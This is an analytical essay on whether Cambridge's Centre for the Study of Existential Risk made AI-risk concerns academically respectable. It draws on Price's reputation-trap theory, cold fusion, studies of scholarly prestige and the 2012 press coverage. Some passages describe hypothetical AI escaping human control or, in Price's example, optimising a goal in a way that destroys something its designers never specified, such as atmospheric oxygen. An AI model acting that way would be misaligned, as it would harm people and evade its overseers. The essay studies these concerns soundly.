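# Did a Cambridge home give academic legitimacy to existential-risk and AI-risk concerns?

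## What was founded at Cambridge, and how AI risk was regarded in 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University studies dangers that could end humanity or bring down civilisation, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, proposed it in 2012. They hoped, among other things, that Cambridge's name would make it easier for serious people to work on subjects that sounded like science fiction. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which deals mainly with AI, grew out of CSER a few years later.

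AI risk is clearly taken more seriously now than it was in 2011, whether or not a Cambridge home was the reason. Price (2024), in *Calling Attention to Elephants*, recalls that the danger of AI escaping human control was then a "fringe topic" with a very small community of researchers, and thinks Tallinn was the first person he had met who took it seriously. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported his estimate as serious news. It also mentioned a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the technology.

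It is unclear how much Cambridge caused this change. Between those dates AI improved enormously, and people with no connection to Cambridge took up the same worry. The subject may already have been gaining respectability when Cambridge adopted it. Price, who has good reason to claim credit, writes only that the Cambridge work may have played some part, especially early on, and that the various influences would be difficult to disentangle.

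### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave much the same definition to the journalist Richard Sergay, who interviewed CSER's leaders for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the centre's funders. In the same set of interviews, Price used a slightly wider definition, which included anything that would end high-technology civilisation and put people back in the dark ages. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm that need not be as severe as an existential one. Price's example was a new pandemic, which could kill millions of people without ending civilisation. A virus that attacked every species of grass might end it. He saw no point in strictly separating the two kinds of risk, because the research interests of the people CSER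 wanted to attract spanned both.

AI risk here means the concern that advanced AI could escape human control or otherwise cause catastrophe, which it could do without being malicious. Price explained to Sergay that the designers of an AI system in effect build a machine to maximise a complicated mathematical function of many variables. The machine may do this in a way that changes another variable, such as the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere, which the designers never mentioned because its proper value seemed too obvious to state. The result would be a disaster, even though the machine had followed its instructions exactly and efficiently. The more powerful the machine, the more an error in those instructions matters. Ó hÉigeartaigh also talked to Sergay about biased loan decisions and lost jobs, which are real problems with AI but count as AI risk here only if they lead to something far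 worse.

Academic legitimacy is the vaguest of these ideas. A subject has it when people whose judgement counts treat it as a proper matter for serious inquiry. There are at least three places to look for it:

- press treatment, meaning whether journalists report on the subject as a real question or as a joke;
- scholarly acceptance, meaning whether journals publish on it and whether researchers in neighbouring fields (here above all AI researchers) think the work worth reading;
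- university commitment, meaning whether a university gives the subject posts, money and a lasting place.

One of these can exist without the others. Newspapers may run respectful articles about a subject that specialists dismiss, and a university may house a centre for years on donors' money without ever paying for a permanent job in it. Evidence of one is therefore weak evidence of the others, and anyone who claims that Cambridge "legitimised" AI risk needs to specify which they mean.

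It also matters whether people accept an idea or only pay attention to it. A person can enjoy an article about killer robots and still think less of the people in it afterwards. Attention is easy to mistake for acceptance, and it is much easier to count, in headlines, audiences and website visits.

### An old idea with a poor reputation

The idea of AI risk was decades old by 2012. Alan Turing spoke and wrote publicly in the early 1950s about machines that might exceed human abilities. I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, developed the idea in a 1965 paper on what he called an ultra-intelligent machine. Good argued that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, because it could do the inventing from then on, including inventing better machines that could improve on themselves in turn, in an "intelligence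 explosion".

Good saw potential benefits as well as dangers in the machine. The University of Cambridge noted in its announcement of CSER that he thought the survival of man depended on building it. Price told Sergay about another passage, in which Good tried to estimate its value. He took £100 billion as the economic worth of the Cambridge economist John Maynard Keynes, and proposed valuing the machine at a "mega-Keynes", a million times as much. But Good added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine might harm humanity by that amount instead of benefiting it.

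So the idea had a distinguished history, a good part of it from Cambridge, and it had more recent supporters as well. Rees published *Our Final Century*, a book on catastrophic risks, in 2003. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had run the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford since 2005, so by 2012 AI risk had already had a home at a famous old English university for seven years.

Universities were willing to hear about AI risk. Bostrom spoke on superintelligence at Claremont McKenna College in California on 14 February 2012, and the college's archive keeps the talk as the Marian Miner Cook Athenaeum's *Superintelligence* (2012). Two days later Tallinn gave *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (2012) at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. In July he spoke on the same theme at the University of Sydney, in a talk that the Centre for the Study of Existential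 Risk lists as *The Intelligence Stairway*. But a university commits itself to very little by giving a speaker a room for an evening, and at Cambridge even that caused some worry.

### The founders, and a lecture in February 2012

Price met Tallinn by chance in 2011. He was about to leave the University of Sydney, where he held a chair and directed a research centre on the philosophy of time, to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge and a fellow of Trinity College. He was also a Fellow of the British Academy, according to his biography at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and had published extensively on causation, truth and physics, but not on AI. When Sergay asked him some years later how large the risk was, Price guessed between zero and 10 per cent this century for AI, and the same for synthetic biology. He added that he was a philosopher who had learned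 most of this by talking to people who knew more, and he called himself an "enabler".

Tallinn brought conviction, money and fame from outside universities. He had been a programmer behind the file-sharing service Kazaa before he worked on Skype. He told Price that in his pessimistic moments he considered an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that someone with such practical experience of the industry thought this.

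Price arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at the Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which puts researchers in touch with policymakers. Price recalls that some of the CSaP team worried the topic was too "way out" for their Distinguished Lecture series. CSaP held the lecture anyway, on 1 February 2012.

There are two accounts of the evening from the time. Loveless (2012), then an intern at CSaP, wrote its report, *The Intelligence Stairway*. Tallinn described a series of agents that had controlled the Earth's future, each of which produced the one that displaced it. Self-replicating molecules came first, then evolution, then human beings, whose technology now shapes the future faster than evolution does. The next step would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, followed by the intelligence explosion and the loss of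 human control. Ecological catastrophe would then be almost inevitable. He thought AGI was most likely to arise by accident, from a bug in somebody's program. He guessed that about 300 people might be able to create it, and he wanted regulation. He argued that the probability was unknown but above zero, and so deserved attention. As reported, that argument is weak, because many things that don't deserve attention also have a probability above zero. Loveless nevertheless thought Tallinn had made a strong case.

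The technology writer John Naughton (2012), in *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?*, was cooler. He had gone to Corpus Christi College expecting a talk about internet telephony, and he attributed the full house to Tallinn's reputation from Skype. He found the audience "intrigued but unconvinced". One man, sceptical almost to the point of derision, objected that Tallinn made far too much of chess programs and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another, whom Naughton took for an economist, doubted that computers would ever understand context. Naughton's colleague Anil Madhavapeddy thought a computer virus could quite easily set off a catastrophe in the physical world without any advanced AI. He considered AGI a distraction from the urgent need to fix insecure software.

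Naughton wasn't persuaded either, but he came away asking why people readily imagine nanotechnology or genetically modified organisms running out of control, but not computers. He wrote that perhaps somebody should think about what those 300 researchers were doing.

Both reports describe the same evening, and one came from the host. Still, they fit Price's memory of a fringe topic, provided that "fringe" does not mean forbidden. In February 2012, months before there was any centre, Cambridge academics came, listened to Tallinn and argued, but they were largely unconvinced.

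Rees had the scientific standing that Tallinn lacked. He was Astronomer Royal and a former President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and he was Master of Trinity when Price and Tallinn met. Few scientists in Britain had a safer reputation. He had also been writing about catastrophic risks for years. Price already knew him and introduced him to Tallinn, and the three formed what the University called an alliance. But Rees is a cosmologist, and none of the three was an academic AI researcher, the group whose opinion on AI risk would count for most.

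### From an announcement to a centre

The University published an article about the proposal on 25 November 2012. The remit covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI, but most of the article was about AI. It opened with Good's paper and discussed AGI at length. Price asked what better place there was than Cambridge to give these issues the prominence and "academic respectability" they deserved.

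At that point CSER had no physical centre and no long-term funding. After the announcement Price approached FHI about raising money together, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council for a project to create "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta put their names to it. Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined an advisory board. Later in 2013 Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities agreed to host CSER, and a donation from Tallinn paid for its first activities. Part of the donation bought some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's working time from FHI, in Oxford, so that he could be CSER's first manager.

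Larger grants followed. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a project on managing extreme technological risk, with five postdoctoral researchers. Then the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave £10 million for CFI, as the University of Cambridge announced in *The future of intelligence* (2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped develop the proposal. In a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he described the new centre as a way to build on CSER's work on high-level AI and put it in a broader context that included autonomous weapons and the responsible development of technology. Price became CFI's academic director and told Sergay that it would look at how to make the best of AI's benefits as well as at its risks.

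The usual founding date for CSER is 2012, but the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, a job advertisement from late 2024, gives 2015. The difference matters to the question of academic legitimacy because for two or three years CSER consisted mostly of a name, three founders, an impressive list of advisers and a part-time manager. If it changed anybody's mind about AI risk in that period, its own research can have had little to do with it.

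The centre's place in the university has since become more settled, but its directorship has not. In 2023, the University announced in *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that it had brought CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, had become CSER's director that summer. By late 2024 he was returning to Columbia, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* offered his successor one year initially. S. M. Amadae, an expert on nuclear security, took over in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* (2026). The current posts in the table come from the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* (2026).

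| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Price meets Tallinn |
| 1 February 2012 | Tallinn lectures at Cambridge on AI risk |
| 25 November 2012 | The University announces the proposal for CSER |
| 2013 | CSER finds a host within Cambridge and starts work on Tallinn's donation |
| 2015 | The University announces CFI; its later job advertisement also gives this year for CSER's establishment |
| 2016 | CFI opens |
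| Summer 2023 | Connelly becomes director of CSER |
| 21 November 2023 | The Institute for Technology and Humanity opens in the School of Arts and Humanities, with CSER and CFI inside it |
| 2025 | Amadae becomes director of CSER |
| 2026 | Both centres keep their names and remain in the Institute, which Stephen Cave and Anna Korhonen co-direct. Amadae directs CSER. At CFI, Rachel Adams is executive director and Cave academic director |

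## How the founders expected Cambridge's reputation to help

In the spring of 2012, in one of the conversations that led to CSER, Price told Rees that people found some of the subjects they wanted to study "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be neglected because of their poor reputation. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls that from then on the founders saw CSER as a "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to offset the subjects' poor reputation.

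Price wrote this ten years later, when things had turned out well for AI risk, and he is the only source for Rees's side of the conversation. But he had already expressed the idea in the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement, where he hoped for "academic respectability" and said that it was an additional danger if sociological reasons kept these risks outside serious investigation. When CSER applied to the Templeton World Charity Foundation about three years later, one of the project's five parts dealt with reputation in science.

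As Price describes it, CSER would help to work out which neglected dangers needed attention and which ones people could safely leave alone. The founders did not plan to make every one of them respectable.

### The reputation trap

Price developed the theory behind the counterweight mainly by writing about cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur in a tabletop apparatus at about room temperature. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced it at a press conference in Utah in 1989. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce their results failed, and within about a year mainstream scientists had dismissed the subject. Price started following it again in late 2011, shortly before the plans for CSER took shape. In a December 2015 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, he called cold fusion's predicament a reputation trap.

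A subject falls into the trap when it gets a bad name, perhaps for good reasons. A scholar who looks at it with an open mind then loses standing, even without endorsing anything. Most scholars have careers to protect, so they keep away. Good evidence, if there is any, goes uncollected or unread, and the lack of respectable work looks like one more reason for the bad name. The people already working on the subject can't repair its reputation by argument, because nobody outside listens to them.

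Price thinks the reasoning that sustains the trap is circular. Scientists ignore new cold fusion results because they "know" that cold fusion is pseudoscience. They "know" this because laboratories failed to reproduce the original results in 1989. But the new results, if they are any good, are evidence that those failures weren't conclusive.

A subject in the trap may also come to deserve a bad reputation that it didn't deserve at first. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes at length from a 1994 essay on cold fusion by David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides of the dispute. Goodstein wrote that refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, so the papers missed the criticism that other science gets. The researchers felt under siege and rarely criticised one another, for fear of helping their opponents. Cranks flourished, which made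 things harder for the serious researchers in the field.

A respected institution can help by making it less risky for scholars' reputations to examine an idea, though it doesn't change the evidence. A young philosopher who writes about machines escaping human control may seem eccentric if she works on her own, but the same work seems like a normal academic job if she has a Cambridge post and a grant, and the Astronomer Royal helped to found her centre. Once enough people do this work, journals have papers to consider and critics have specific arguments to criticise.

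Price saw a second way to help, by persuading scientists that it is irrational to shun such subjects when a mistake would do great harm. CSER tried this too, with a 2017 workshop at Trinity College on risk and the culture of science. Philosophers of science met researchers whom the organisers called "mavericks", who worked on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. These researchers discussed the reputational problems they felt they had faced in their own work.

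All this assumes that science is too conservative, an idea the founders took from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. He observed that scientists are under strong pressure to work within the ideas that currently dominate their field. But *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of submissions to 49 journals, found no strong association between a paper's novelty and what reviewers recommended. In the physics journals, reviewers tended to favour papers that were both novel and conventional. This is some evidence against the idea that referees penalise novelty itself. However, a reputation trap would do most of its harm earlier, by deterring researchers from writing papers at all, and a study of submissions can't count unwritten papers. The trap is also hard to test for, because a subject with nothing worth studying would have few papers too.

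Price accepts that reputation saves scientists from wasting their time, and CSER conceded in its application to Templeton that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Price objects to reputation's influence only where wrongly dismissing an idea could be disastrous.

AI risk was probably never as deep in a reputation trap as cold fusion. People associated it with science fiction, but it had not failed laboratory tests as cold fusion had. Bostrom had worked on it at Oxford for years, and the people who heard Tallinn in Cambridge argued with him, whereas most physicists would not even argue about cold fusion. If AI risk was easier to make respectable, Cambridge's reputation was more likely to help, but it was also less necessary, and somebody else might soon have achieved the same result.

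### The argument from false negatives

Here, a false negative is dismissing a real danger, and a false positive is taking seriously a danger that doesn't exist. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work inspired some of CSER's, points out that institutions rightly treat the two errors differently. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both decide how much evidence to require based on which error is worse.

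Price applied this to dangerous technologies. The worse the possible harm, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can responsibly ignore it, or "Big Bang, Low Bar", in the slogan that Messinger and colleagues repeat from his earlier work. In its simplest form, a danger is worth studying when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size and *C* is the cost of the study.

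Suppose, for illustration, that a danger has a probability of one in 1,000 and would do £100 trillion of damage. The expected loss is then £100 billion, which is 10,000 times the cost of a £10 million research programme. The expected loss would still exceed the programme's cost if the probability were one in a million, and would equal it at one in ten million.

This is too generous, because studying a danger doesn't remove it. A more careful version multiplies the left side by *r*, the share of the expected loss that the study would prevent:

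*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

If the programme prevents a thousandth of the loss, it is worth £100 million, ten times its cost. If it prevents only one part in 100,000, it is worth £1 million, a tenth of its cost, and the money is better spent elsewhere. So besides saying that AI might be catastrophic, the founders need some reason to think that philosophers and social scientists in Cambridge could do something about it. A new centre could answer that it would find out whether anything could be done, but that answer stops being convincing after a few years.

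None of this gives anyone a reason to believe in the danger. In the example, the person who pays for the study thinks the odds are 999 to one against the harm. A larger *H* lowers the probability at which study becomes worthwhile but does not change *p*. Price makes the same distinction when he says he is much more confident that AI risk and cold fusion need study than about what the study will find.

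The distinction answers a common dismissal. A 2016 *New Scientist* editorial said there was still no compelling reason to think cold fusion would work. Price replied that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. A ship's captain should post a lookout unless he has a compelling reason to be confident that there are no icebergs ahead.

The inequality also improves on Tallinn's appeal to a probability above zero, because it shows how far above zero the probability must be. Unfortunately, for human extinction that threshold is barely above zero. When *H* is large enough, almost any scenario meets it, including many that nobody should spend money on. Estimates of *p* are much too rough to separate those from the rest. No one has a method that can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe from a one-in-a-million chance, although the difference might determine whether the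 study is worthwhile.

For cold fusion, Price suggested a bar of 5 per cent, which he called generous. He says his critics mostly accepted the principle but replied that the real probability was far lower. His argument therefore shifted the dispute to the size of *p*, which was probably the right thing to dispute, but did not end it. In 2015 Price asked whether science could avoid harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates", and said he wasn't sure.

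A university can't study every idea that passes such a low bar, so it will still choose partly by the reputation of each idea's supporters.

### Whether prestige moves ideas at all

The counterweight could work only if scholars judged ideas partly by who was behind them, and they do, at least when they review papers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports a large experiment with a single finance manuscript. The manuscript had two authors, both at Chapman University in California. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was early in his career and had 42. Both also helped to write up the experiment.

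The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the manuscript. Some invitations named Smith as the corresponding author, some named Inoua and some named no author. Those who agreed knew that their reports would be part of a scientific study, but not what the study was about. They sent in 534 reports.

Huber and colleagues measured the effect of a name on the verdict using the 313 reports from people whose invitation had no name, because a famous name in the invitation might attract a different sort of reviewer. The manuscript these people then opened carried Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The top row of the table covers everyone who answered an invitation, and the other rows cover the 313 reports.

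| Reviewers' response | Inoua named | No name | Smith named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to review | 28.5% | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| Recommended rejection | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Recommended acceptance or minor revision | 10% | 24% | 59% |
| Agreed that the subject was worth investigating | about 42% | about 50% | about 76% |

The last row matters most for Cambridge because it covers whether reviewers thought the subject worth investigating, which is the judgement the founders of CSER wanted to change. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were much more likely to think it was, and they also thought better of how he had done the work. On the subject's worth, Smith's famous name helped more than Inoua's unknown one hurt, and the difference between Inoua's name and no name could be chance.

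Authors seem to suspect that a strong reputation helps a paper under review. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* covers 156,015 submissions to physics journals whose publisher had begun to encourage authors to hide their names. Lead authors with more citations were less likely to hide theirs, though some may have thought it pointless because readers would recognise their work anyway.

The experiment with Smith's name is strong evidence about the effect of a person's name, but weak evidence about the effect of a research centre's. Both authors belonged to the same university, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of affiliation. Huber and colleagues kept affiliation constant because earlier research had found that it affects reviews, which is some reason to expect that a university's name matters. Smith was also famous for economics, so the reviewers may have reasonably inferred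 that he knew what he was doing. An AI researcher could not infer as much from the names of Rees and Price. Finally, the paper was about finance, which is a respectable subject, and an eminent name that helps such a paper may do nothing for one whose subject the referee thinks absurd.

Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, looked at institutions instead. They had data on 5,032 academics in all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada, and on about 200,000 publications by roughly half of them. They ranked departments by how well their graduates did at getting academic jobs in the other departments. For each of five research topics, they then asked whether the topic first reached a department when it hired someone who already worked on it or when someone already there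 took it up.

They found 241 cases in which a department adopted one of the topics, and 88 of these, or 37 per cent, came through hiring. In 81 per cent of those 88, the new person had come from a more prestigious university. Ideas that spread through hiring would mostly move down the ranking whatever anyone thought of them, because only about 12 per cent of these academics had jobs at a more prestigious place than the one that trained them.

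Hiring accounted for significantly more adoptions than chance would produce in four of the topics. The exception was deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, where hiring accounted for 35 per cent of adoptions, compared with the 34 per cent expected by chance. Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning may have been so popular, or so good, that departments adopted it without needing to hire anyone.

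The claim about prestige comes from a simulation in which an idea starts in one department and spreads along each hiring link with a fixed probability, which stands for the idea's quality. Ideas that started in prestigious departments reached more of the network than equally good ideas from elsewhere. The advantage was largest for weak ideas, while strong ones tended to spread widely wherever they began. Prestigious departments do better in this model only because many other departments hire their graduates. The model leaves out the influence of a famous name, so real prestige could have a larger effect.

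This doesn't carry over easily to CSER, which began without a steady supply of doctoral students who could take jobs in computer science departments. If ideas move mainly with people, CSER's influence on other universities should have come slowly, as its few researchers found jobs elsewhere. In the simulation, prestige also helps most when an idea would not have spread well without it, so a large effect from Cambridge would not show that the idea itself was strong.

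There is also evidence that a famous supporter can completely fail to make a field respectable. In October 1989 the physicist Edward Teller, one of the most famous in America, spoke at a workshop on cold fusion that the National Science Foundation helped to sponsor. He thought success improbable but argued for further work as pure science. *The New York Times* reported favourably on the workshop on its front page. Within weeks the US Department of Energy issued a largely negative report, and the field's reputation did not recover.

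Four years later Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist whom Goodstein admired, presented new cold fusion results to the physics faculty at the University of Rome. He had prepared carefully and had answers to the main objections. In Goodstein's account, which Messinger and colleagues reproduce, the senior professors listened politely but took in nothing. If they felt anything, it was sadness that so fine a scientist had not given up his obsession. Cold fusion had hurt Scaramuzzi's reputation rather than gaining credibility from it.

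### What cold fusion shows about the method

Price's favourite example of a counterweight that worked is Google. From the mid-2010s, the company paid for research on cold fusion at several well-known laboratories. Two of its engineers had concluded that existing technologies couldn't remove carbon from the energy system, so unlikely alternatives were worth investigating. The example applies the false-negative argument to a missed benefit instead of a danger.

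The researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effects that believers in cold fusion claim. They thought the question was still open because they had not managed to create the conditions under which the effect might occur. They also learned some useful things about metals loaded with hydrogen.

Cold fusion's reputation still improved. Price describes the scientific results as mainly negative and the reputational results as immediate and strongly positive. The European Union gave two teams about €4 million and €5.7 million for 2020 to 2024, and the official description of the smaller project mentioned Google's funding together with its failure to find anything. The US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research later awarded $10 million to several teams. Laboratories could now say openly that they worked on cold fusion.

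This is good evidence that a powerful backer can get a subject out of a trap. It is less clear that Google's reputation was the cause, because Google also brought money, several laboratories at once and a paper in *Nature*, none of which Teller or Scaramuzzi had to offer. In 2012 the Cambridge founders were somewhere between Google and those two scientists. They had a more imposing name than any single scientist, but no long-term funding or results.

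The example also shows that an idea's respectability is a poor guide to whether it is true. Cold fusion became more respectable just after a careful and expensive search had failed to find it. Price can reply that respectability should depend on the importance of the question and not on the answer, and his own inequality supports him. But funders, journalists and students don't always separate the two, and many of them will take the existence of a Cambridge centre or a Google programme as a sign that the idea has merit. If AI risk gained respect from Cambridge's name, that respect is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

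Price has sometimes gone further than calling for inquiry. His *Aeon* essay was hopeful about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said he had a working cold fusion reactor, and Price took bets at long odds that Rossi or a rival inventor, Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not, and that there was evidence Rossi had been dishonest with his American backer. He still thought Godes's claims were probably true.

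By 2022 Price gave at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that said it was getting large amounts of heat from such reactions. He asked readers to make their own estimate from a timeline on the company's website. His reasons included the company's industrial partners and thirty years of other reported results. But he had argued that a 5 per cent chance was reason enough to look at the subject, and that argument doesn't support a figure of 80 per cent. Someone who has spent years defending a shunned field, and has had dinner with its leading figures, may find it hard to stay curious about it without becoming convinced.

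In Rossi's case, at least, the bad reputation turned out to be the better guide. But a good reputation can also mislead. Price had first become interested in Rossi through a bet with a physicist friend, who found Rossi's reactor less believable than another report from Italy, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The friend trusted the neutrino report more because respectable scientists had done the work. Their result turned out to be wrong because someone on the team had not properly tightened an optical cable.

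Some readers publicly wondered what the essay would do to Price's reputation, and friends objected vehemently. A physicist on the committee for an annual collection of Australian science writing vetoed an updated version. Price saw the veto as an example of the trap. He may be right, but the physicist may also have thought the piece was too kind to Rossi, which it was. A theory that treats rejection as a symptom of the trap needs some independent way to recognise when a piece is rejected on its merits.

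The biologist Jerry Coyne published one such rejection two days after the *Aeon* essay appeared, in Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). He argued that scientists ignored cold fusion because they had rushed to reproduce the original results and failed, and because of the crankish atmosphere around the field. He also argued that the incentives ran both ways, since whoever confirmed cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. He called this an "anti-reputation trap". This is a good point about a scientist who expects to succeed. It is less persuasive for one who thinks success is improbable but worth a try, since that scientist would face embarrassment just for taking part and would win the prize only by succeeding.

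Besides discussing the physics, Coyne told his readers that Price held a Cambridge chair and a senior post at CSER, that the Templeton World Charity Foundation had supported the work, and that Rees had won the Templeton Prize in 2011. Coyne has long objected to Templeton's efforts to bring science and spirituality together, and he guessed that the foundation liked the essay because it disparaged the scientific establishment. He thus used the institutional ties that were supposed to lend cold fusion some respectability as evidence against the people who had them.

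The damage seems to have been small. Coyne neutrally described CSER as a think tank on the serious risks of modern technology, and he did not criticise research on AI. He objected to Price's judgement and Templeton's money. But one of his readers, who admired Price's work on the philosophy of time, commented that it was a "shame" about him, much as the professors in Rome had felt about Scaramuzzi.

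## Whether the press took the subject more seriously

Far more people probably heard of CSER from the news than from Coyne's blog. The biggest burst of early coverage came in the last week of November 2012, when the centre had no staff and had published nothing. For a few days, journalists wrote a great deal about AI risk because of Cambridge. It is a separate question whether they wrote about it more respectfully or came to treat Cambridge people as the authorities on it.

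### The launch stories

The University of Cambridge's announcement gave reporters plenty of material, including Tallinn's remark about dying in an AI accident, Price's warning of a "Pandora's box" moment, and the fact that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Journalists added robots and Terminators, the killing machines of the Arnold Schwarzenegger films, though the announcement mentioned neither.

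The Associated Press was the most restrained of the large news organisations. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, asked whether computers might take over the world, and reported that philosophers and scientists at Cambridge thought the question deserved serious study. Her only film reference was to HAL, the computer in *2001*. The founders were also open with the press about wanting to make the subject respectable. Hui quoted Price as saying that people tended to regard AI risk as a "flakey concern" and that he wanted to push it forward in "the respectable scientific community".

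The same phrase about the scientific community appears in the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, below a picture of a Terminator. The article explained the plot of the Terminator films and ended by joking that the centre would open the next year if the human race survived. It also reported that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. But Price had said it was dangerous to dismiss risks of unknown size and timing, and the machines he described were indifferent to people, not rebelling against them.

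The *Daily Mail* announced in its headline that a "Terminator centre" was to open at Cambridge University. Fox News ran much the same headline for American readers, *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*. The article was better than its headline, and quoted Price on machines that are "simply indifferent to us" and Rees on how the public worries about small risks and ignores improbable disasters.

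There is one rough count of the framing. It comes from LessWrong, a web forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years. A reader there went through the 16 news stories linked in the post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012):

| Feature of the story | Stories out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Picture from the *Terminator* films | 8 |
| Reference to *Terminator* in the text | 11 |
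| No *Terminator* picture, and no mention of HAL or Schwarzenegger | 1 |

The exception was *New Scientist*, whose *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) listed robots that escape human control alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change. One person did the coding, and the post's writer had picked the stories, so the proportions are only a guide. But the trade press was similar. IT Pro ran *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, and Silicon UK ran *Cambridge Centre To Study Prospect Of Robot Apocalypse*. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) included the words "believe it or not".

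A Terminator picture doesn't necessarily show contempt for the subject. One LessWrong commenter thought the films could be a starting point from which curious readers moved on to more realistic ideas. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, was less hopeful. He argued in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* that people decide very quickly, from surface features, whether a message is too silly to consider, and that silliness spreads by association. If a story about AI risk looks like a story about killer robots, readers will dismiss it, whatever the researchers said. He thought the coverage reduced the study of AI threats to "boffins pondering terminators", while people still weren't supposed to make fun of climate change.

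At least one columnist reacted just as Sandberg feared. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, published in a local Canadian newspaper, Steven Hill found three of the subjects on the BBC's list of the centre's work "perfectly reasonable", including biotechnology and climate change. The robots struck him as science fiction, mild paranoia, or worse. Neither the respectability of the other subjects nor Cambridge's reputation made him take AI risk seriously.

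### Whether Cambridge was the story

Sandberg attributed the amount of coverage to journalists' liking for extreme contrasts, in this case "staid old Cambridge looking at wild future threats." Of the six headlines he collected, three named Cambridge and the other three referred only to scientists.

The timing also suggests that the idea alone wasn't newsworthy. LessWrong's members had known about the plan for CSER since April 2012, but the big outlets covered it only when the University announced it in November. By the time of the forum post, Google News had grouped 119 sources under the story. The post's author remarked that FHI and the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit devoted to AI risk, did not often get this kind of attention, although CSER had yet to publish anything.

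But FHI was at Oxford, which is about as old and famous as Cambridge, so a great university's name can't have been enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at FHI, explained in a reply to the post that CSER had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign, with some big names and good support in Cambridge. The opening of a new centre is also more newsworthy than the continued existence of a seven-year-old research group. Having a founder who had helped to build Skype may also have helped.

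Cambridge's name probably did a good deal to get the story into the news, but partly because it made the story funnier. The founders wanted the university's reputation to make the subject more respectable, while many headline writers were entertained by the contrast between such a respectable university and killer robots. Harper's magazine reduced the story to a single deadpan sentence about the centre's warning against complacency over a robot uprising.

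Some journalists treated the subject as academic because a university had adopted it, as the founders wanted. A clear example is a French press item that CSER keeps in translation on its website. It began by saying that the destruction of humanity through technology had once interested screenwriters and was "now a university discipline". That description was premature, since the centre had no employees at the time.

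### What the founders could publish themselves

Rees wrote an article himself for *The Guardian* during the launch. According to the LessWrong reader who did the count, his text was short and clear and contained no science fiction, but the newspaper still put the Terminator in the header.

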